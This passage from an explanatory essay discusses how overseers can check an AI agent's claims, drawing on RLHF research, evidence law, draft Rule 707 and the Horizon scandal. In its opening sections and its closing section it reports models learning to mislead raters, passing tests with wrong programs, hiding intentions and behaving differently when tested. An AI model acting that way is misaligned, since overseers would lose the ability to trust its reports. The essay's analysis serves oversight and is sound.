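| Programs, two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The raters worked at least as hard on the trained models' answers. They still used the full three minutes on stories, and spent slightly longer on programs. The trained models invented more plausible statistics, argued more consistently for wrong answers and wrote tangled programs that passed every test a student tried. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the wrong answers misled people far less often.

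Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and report serious problems in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The model that predicted ratings never saw the stories. The model in training saw only a short opening passage, which in about 87% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question, so it had little chance to learn to be right and could learn mostly to persuade. In one of the three settings, they switched to a newer model, gave both models the full story and let the trained model reason first. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer increased at the expense of accuracy.

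The missing text may not be the whole explanation. Chandna and colleagues had reproduced the decline in accuracy with the older model. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance and the decline did not reappear. They did not repeat the tests on people, and they accept that rewarding a model for approval creates an incentive to mislead.

The original study is therefore weak evidence of how often ordinary training teaches models to persuade. But it shows that people can be easy to fool even when they have the story in front of them. It also suggests that the checker should see the evidence behind an answer. If M's provider trained M against a verifier that saw the finance report but not the ledger, the verifier could reward M only for sounding right.

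Checking solutions against known answers is the other safeguard. Kirchner and colleagues tried a version of their game that rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier. In each round, they kept training until fewer than a fifth of the prover's solutions were correct. The verifiers generally became harder to fool, but a small pilot found no significant improvement in people's judgements.

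For claim (e), that the agent coded the 1,000 invoices correctly, a provider could take known answers from past invoices whose codes auditors had confirmed or corrected. It would have far fewer known answers for claim (f), because few suppliers default.

The sneaky prover could also be useful after training. Kirchner and colleagues suggest using its subtle errors to train models that criticise other models' work. A company could plant such errors when it tests its reviewers, as long as it kept the sneaky model away from the live accounts.

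### Must the explanation be the real reason?

A translator's explanation may have little to do with how the solver found its answer. Kim and Lee call a translation "faithful" if it ends with the same answer as the solver's, but researchers who study explanations normally use the word for an account of how the model actually reached its answer. Kirchner and colleagues distinguish explanations of this second kind, which describe the model's reasoning, right or wrong, from legible solutions, which let a reader check the answer without considering how the model found it. Zhang and colleagues' protocol, in which a person questions a model, likewise requires only that the person can check what the model says.

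For claim (c), that is all the director needs. The multipliers prove the limit on cost even if the agent found the schedule by luck. Similarly, an appeal court reviews the reasons stated in a judge's written opinion and does not try to find out what first swayed the judge.

The agent's real reason for an answer matters when the check leaves some questions unanswered. Suppose the agent forecasts a default because the supplier is based in a certain country, and a translator then writes a justification from the supplier's debts and late deliveries. Every fact in the justification may be true and easy to confirm, but it would lead the director to expect the agent to treat a debt-free supplier from the same country differently, and the agent might not. Because a checkable explanation supports only one answer, the director needs evidence about how the agent actually decides in order to predict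 its next answer or learn whether it is pursuing some aim of its own.

Besides accuracy, a separate translator has the advantage that the provider can train only the translation for readability and keep the solver's rough working as a second record. Kirchner and colleagues warn that training a model's working to look good could teach the model to hide its intentions. The rough working may be incomplete or hard to follow, but nobody has rewarded the solver for making it persuasive.

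### Records written to be accepted

The law of evidence also influences how people keep records, although the comparison with training a model is an inference. Federal Rule of Evidence 803(6) exempts business records from the hearsay rule if they meet certain conditions, which a custodian can certify under Rule 902(11). One condition is that someone recorded the events promptly. A company that knows this and may one day have to prove a delivery in court has good reason to make its warehouse staff log each delivery on the day it arrives, even without instruction from a judge.

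Courts also distrust records that companies create for use in lawsuits. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), a railroad offered as evidence a statement that its engineer had given two days after a crossing accident. The company took such statements regularly, but the Supreme Court refused to treat this one as a business record because its main use was in lawsuits, not in running trains. A delivery log is more trustworthy because a warehouse needs accurate logs to operate, whether or not anyone sues.

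M has no such independent need for an accurate explanation. If its provider trains it on the exact checks that the director uses, it may learn to pass those checks and little else, like the programs that passed every test the students wrote. The director can guard against this by keeping some checks out of the training. If M passes the checks used in training much more often than equally hard ones that were kept out, the training has improved its ability to pass those particular checks more than it has improved its bookkeeping.

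## When authentic output is wrong

Claim (f) is that a named supplier will probably default this year. Even if the provider's signature is valid, the log is complete, and the agent cites only genuine documents and reports their contents accurately, the forecast can still be bad. M may have learned about defaults from years when credit was cheap, or it may treat every late delivery as a sign of collapse. Signatures and logs would not reveal either fault.

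Courts have one test for whether evidence is genuine and another for whether an expert's methods are reliable. US rule-makers have spent three years on a gap between the two tests, which arises when AI output amounts to an expert's opinion but no expert presents it.

### What a certificate leaves open

Suppose the company cancels the supplier's contract because of the forecast, the supplier sues, and the company wants to show the forecast to the jury. An engineer can certify under Rule 902(13) that the forecast came from M, so no witness has to authenticate it. But the certificate doesn't establish that the forecast is reliable, so the supplier can accept that M produced it and still argue that M is bad at forecasting.

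How much the company must then prove depends on who presents the forecast. If a credit analyst used M to reach an opinion, Rule 702, which governs expert witnesses, applies. The company must show that the testimony will probably help the jury, rests on sufficient facts, comes from reliable methods and applies those methods reliably to this supplier. The supplier's lawyer can also question the analyst in front of the jury.

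If a clerk types the question into M and reads out the answer, Rule 702 does not clearly apply. Furman's example is facial recognition, where the witness may have merely "pressed the button" without knowing how the system works. At the committee's meeting in May 2026, the federal defender Nicole Owens said that her colleagues already see AI analysis offered without an expert. She said that a plain copy of a phone's contents may need no expert, but that an AI tool that searches the copy for patterns and relationships does an expert's work. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, added that a judge could currently admit such a conclusion through an ordinary witness with no check under Rule 702.

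### An accuracy test among the authentication rules

One authentication rule, Rule 901(b)(9), does mention accuracy. It lets a party authenticate an item by describing the process or system that produced it and showing that the process "produces an accurate result". But the party only has to meet the usual low standard for authentication, so the rule doesn't supply the missing check on M. If a judge puts the chance that M's method is reliable at 40% but accepts that a reasonable juror could put it above 50%, the forecast would pass Rule 901(b)(9) and fail Rule 702.

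The law professor Edward Imwinkelried wants the committee to repeal Rule 901(b)(9). *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*, quotes his argument at length. He argues that the other methods in Rule 901(b) authenticate a particular letter, recording or image, while this one concerns a system that can produce any number of items, each of which still needs authentication. He calls it "an apple among oranges" and thinks a judge should apply a stricter standard to the validity of a system.

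The committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, agreed that the provision confuses authenticity with reliability, but he advised against repeal because parties might need it for readings from simple machines, such as electric scales and blood pressure monitors. In November 2025, the committee called the provision "an odd fit for an authenticity rule" but left it in place.

The essay tests Capra's worry against federal opinions from January 2020 to April 2026. Only nineteen discussed authentication under Rule 901(b)(9), and almost all concerned phones, computers or trackers. The party offering the evidence had relied on the provision in just two. In ten of the other seventeen, the court found the evidence admissible or potentially admissible anyway. Repealing the provision would therefore probably disrupt little, although a search of written opinions would miss scale readings that nobody disputed.

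Some of these cases also show the problem with combining the questions of genuineness and accuracy. A federal court in Mississippi refused to treat data on a UPS truck's movements as self-authenticating because the certificates did not address the system's accuracy. That is a sensible objection to relying on the data, but it has little to do with whether they came from the truck. An overseer who uses one test for both questions can also make the opposite mistake and accept a forecast on weak evidence of accuracy because the bar for genuineness is low.

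### Draft Rule 707

The committee decided to fill the gap with a new rule. It had amended Rule 702 as recently as 2023, and thought a passage about machines would be out of place in a rule for all experts. The text it published in August 2025 covered "machine-generated evidence" that a party offered without an expert witness. If the same content would have counted as expert testimony from a person, it had to meet the requirements of Rule 702 to be admitted. The text exempted "simple scientific instruments".

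The law firm Proskauer reports that the committee's own example was an AI diagnostic report in a malpractice case, concluding that a doctor missed a diagnosis. The draft applied only when a party acknowledged that a machine had produced the evidence. Draft Rule 901(c), on deepfakes, covers items whose origin is disputed.

By the February 2026 deadline the committee had received 59 written comments. Three supported the rule as it stood, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Many objected to its breadth. The American Association for Justice (AAJ), which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, feared that courts would apply it to location data and surveillance footage they now routinely admit. The exemption for simple instruments did little to clarify which evidence the rule covered. AAJ (2026) pointed out that a mercury thermometer, one of the committee's examples of a simple instrument,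 is not a machine that generates anything, and that a Google Maps result is very different from a thermometer reading.

The Washington Legal Foundation supported the rule's goal in *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) but warned that the text would let in more unreliable testimony. A rule that lists the conditions for admitting machine output without an expert gives parties a way to avoid calling one. But if courts did insist on experts, poorer litigants might be unable to afford people qualified to analyse a complex AI system.

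People also disagreed about borrowing the test from Rule 702. Testimony in the January 2026 hearing papers of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) urged the committee to write standards for machine opinions so that readers wouldn't each have to translate language meant for human experts. Separate standards pose a difficulty because many experts use AI. M's forecast would face one test if a clerk presented it, but if a credit analyst relied on it, the forecast and the analyst would each face a test.

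### The May 2026 redraft

The redraft in Furman replaces "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence", drops the exemption for instruments and requires reasonable notice to the other side. It also exempts facts that courts can accept without proof because nobody could reasonably dispute them, such as a distance on Google Maps.

The largest change is that a party offering AI output must ordinarily provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In "exceptional circumstances" the judge may accept other proof, and the draft note mentions convincing validation tests and objective studies that show a low error rate. The committee preferred this to two stricter versions, one that always required an expert to establish reliability and another that also required an expert at trial whom the opponent could cross-examine.

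The draft note lists factors for judges to consider. They suit an overseer's purposes well, although applying them to claim (f) is an inference:

| Factor in the draft note | What the director could ask about claim (f) |
|---|---|
| Whether the inputs are sufficient and the training data represent the population in the case | Did M learn from companies of this supplier's size, industry and country? |
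| Whether anyone has validated the process in similar circumstances | How often did M's past forecasts for similar suppliers come true? |
| What records the system keeps or deletes, and whether someone can reproduce or audit the output | Can an auditor run the forecast again on the same documents? |
| Whether independent bodies have evaluated the system, and whether they and the opponent have access to it | Has anyone other than the provider tested M's forecasts? |
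| Whether the opponent has enough information about how and why the process works | Could the supplier find out which facts produced the forecast? |

Some AI systems reach results that nobody can explain. The note says that judges should usually exclude such results, but that a party can overcome the problem with an expert who describes how developers trained the system and with validation studies that show few errors. This concession is reasonable because M's explanation for a forecast may not be the real reason for it, and M's past results are therefore often better evidence than the explanation.

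The redraft remains a draft with no legal force. In May the committee agreed that it would have to publish the new text for another round of comments, but postponed publication so that technologists and litigators could discuss the draft at its autumn meeting, which was held in Boston in October 2026. Law360 reports that officials are moving towards shelving the whole AI project. Even if the committee continues, the *Texas Law Review* essay gives December 2029 as the earliest possible effective date.

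### Hearsay, or no new rule

Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, proposes a different way to fill the gap. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) reprints the abstract of his article. Bellin thinks the existing rules work well when an expert relies on AI, and that courts can deal with forgeries. The problem arises when an ordinary witness repeats an AI system's output. No rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. If a colleague had told the officer the same thing, the hearsay rule would normally exclude the testimony, so Bellin would extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI. Courts could still admit some of those statements, as they do with human hearsay.

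The committee doubts that hearsay law fits, because its usual remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. But courts already admit some hearsay without cross-examination when the circumstances make it trustworthy, and a model is easier to question than an absent person. With access to M, the supplier could request the forecast again with one fact altered, such as its own country, and see whether the probability changes. The draft note to Rule 707 itself suggests that an opponent could attack AI output by showing earlier inconsistencies.

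The harder problem is that the existing hearsay exceptions rest on facts about people. Courts admit an excited utterance, for example, because a startled person has little time to invent a story, and that reasoning does not apply to M. The exception for business records could cover forecasts that M makes every month, but regular production doesn't make a forecast accurate. Bellin's approach would stop the clerk from simply reading out M's answer, but courts would still need evidence of how well M forecasts to decide which answers to admit.

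The Justice Department would prefer no new rule. Its representative, Elizabeth Shapiro, told the committee that judges can already demand an expert under Rule 611, which gives them control over how parties present evidence, and that the problem has not yet appeared in court. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association say it already has, especially in criminal cases. The department and defense lawyers both have a stake in this dispute, since prosecutors would have to meet the new requirements and defendants would benefit from them.

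Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) suggests that the delay may reveal whether the problem is big enough to justify a rule. The delay can only do so if someone notices when the output is wrong. British courts took well over a decade to recognise that an accounting system had been producing false evidence.

### The Post Office's computer

From 1984, English law required anyone relying on a computer record in a criminal trial to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, concluded that this was too burdensome, and Parliament repealed the requirement in 1999. Courts then relied on an older presumption that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise.

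The Post Office was just then installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Self-employed subpostmasters ran many of the branches, and the Post Office held them responsible for missing money. Bugs in Horizon could make it report shortfalls that did not exist. Jo Hamilton, who ran a branch in Hampshire, saw a shortfall of about £2,000 double while she followed instructions from the helpline. She later pleaded guilty to false accounting after the Post Office dropped a charge of theft.

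The presumption meant prosecutors did not have to prove that Horizon worked. A defendant had to produce some evidence of a fault, but Fujitsu and the Post Office held the error records. Without those records, many subpostmasters could say only that they had not taken the money. More than 900 people were convicted in cases that involved Horizon, about 700 of them in prosecutions the Post Office itself brought.

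Checking where the figures came from would not have helped these defendants, because the printouts really did come from Horizon. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs had caused false shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge. The Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament overturned hundreds more by statute in 2024. The presumption contributed to the disaster, and so did the Post Office's failure to investigate faults properly and disclose what it knew. But the right to rebut a presumption offers little protection when the other side holds the evidence needed to do so.

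The Ministry of Justice began reform in January 2025 with a call for evidence on how to replace the presumption. It proposed separating evidence that software generates from material that a device merely captures, so that text messages, photographs and breathalyser readings would fall outside any new requirement. The American committee struggled to draw much the same line around "machine-generated evidence".

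A company can repeat the Post Office's mistake without going to court. If the agent reports that a cashier's till is $5,000 short, the manager may assume the software is right and ask the cashier to explain. The manager should first check the shortfall against a record the agent does not write, such as the bank statement, and give the cashier a list of the agent's known faults and past corrections.

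### What 300 clean trials prove

A validation record shows how a method performed on cases with known answers. Suppose an auditor gives the agent 300 past invoices whose correct codes are known, and the agent codes all of them correctly. If its true error rate were 1% or higher, the chance of this would be at most 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%.

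The same reasoning gives a useful rule of thumb. After n trials without an error:

**upper limit on the error rate, with 95% confidence ≈ 3 ÷ n**

Showing that the error rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without an error, and showing that it is below 0.01% takes about 30,000. One error in 300 trials raises the upper limit on the rate from 1% to about 1.6%. The auditor would then need about 470 trials in total, with no further errors, to bring the limit back to 1%.

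By randomly checking this month's invoices, the director learns only about this month's work. A validation record can also support next month's work if those invoices resemble the ones in the test, so each claim takes much less work to verify. The calculation assumes that the 300 cases are a random draw from the agent's future work. If the provider picked easy invoices, the 1% limit applies only to easy invoices.

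Selective reporting has a similar effect. Suppose a provider tests 20 versions of a model, each with an error rate of 1%, on separate sets of 300 cases. The chance that at least one version makes no errors is about 63%. A customer who sees only that version's results would conclude that its error rate is probably below 1%. This is a good reason to consider independent evaluation, as the draft note does, and to have the evaluator report every test.

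For claim (f), the director should check whether M's probabilities match how often suppliers default. Counting errors does not work, because a forecast that a supplier will "probably" default allows for it to survive. Suppose M gave each of 100 suppliers a 70% chance of default. If M is right and the defaults are independent, there is about a 95% chance that between 61 and 79 will default. If only 45 default, M is too pessimistic.

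Few companies have 100 suppliers in that much trouble, so the director would probably need results from the provider's other customers. Defaults are also not independent, because a recession can cause many at once. The director would therefore learn much less from 100 forecasts made in one bad year than from 100 spread over ten years.

### When a good record stops applying

The most common problem is that conditions change. Suppose a tenth of this month's invoices come from a foreign subsidiary and the 300 test cases included none like them. The record limits the error rate to about 1% on the familiar invoices but provides no evidence about the subsidiary's. If the agent got all of the subsidiary's invoices wrong, its overall error rate could be nearly 11% and still be consistent with the test. The provider may also update M, and the old version's record is weaker evidence about the new one.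 The director can rerun the invoice test in an afternoon after each update, but would have to wait a year to learn whether the new version's forecasts of default are accurate.

Even a perfectly representative test can miss rare, severe errors. Suppose the agent sends one payment in 10,000 to a fraudster, and each such payment loses $2 million. A test of 300 trials has a 97% chance of including none of these errors. Yet the average loss is $200 per payment, five times the $40 cost of a full check. For large payments, a 1% limit on the error rate therefore doesn't justify skipping the full check. The company would do better to cap the amount the agent can send without approval, since a cap limits the loss from errors that no affordable test would find.

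A model may also behave differently when its input looks like a test. During evaluations, some models do produce text suggesting that they are being tested. If such a model works more carefully during tests, even thousands of clean trials may be poor evidence of how it ordinarily works. Using M's real forecasts as the trials makes such a difference in behavior less likely. The director could file each forecast with its date and probability, and compare it with the outcome a year later. But the company would have to act on the first year's forecasts before it knew whether they were any good.
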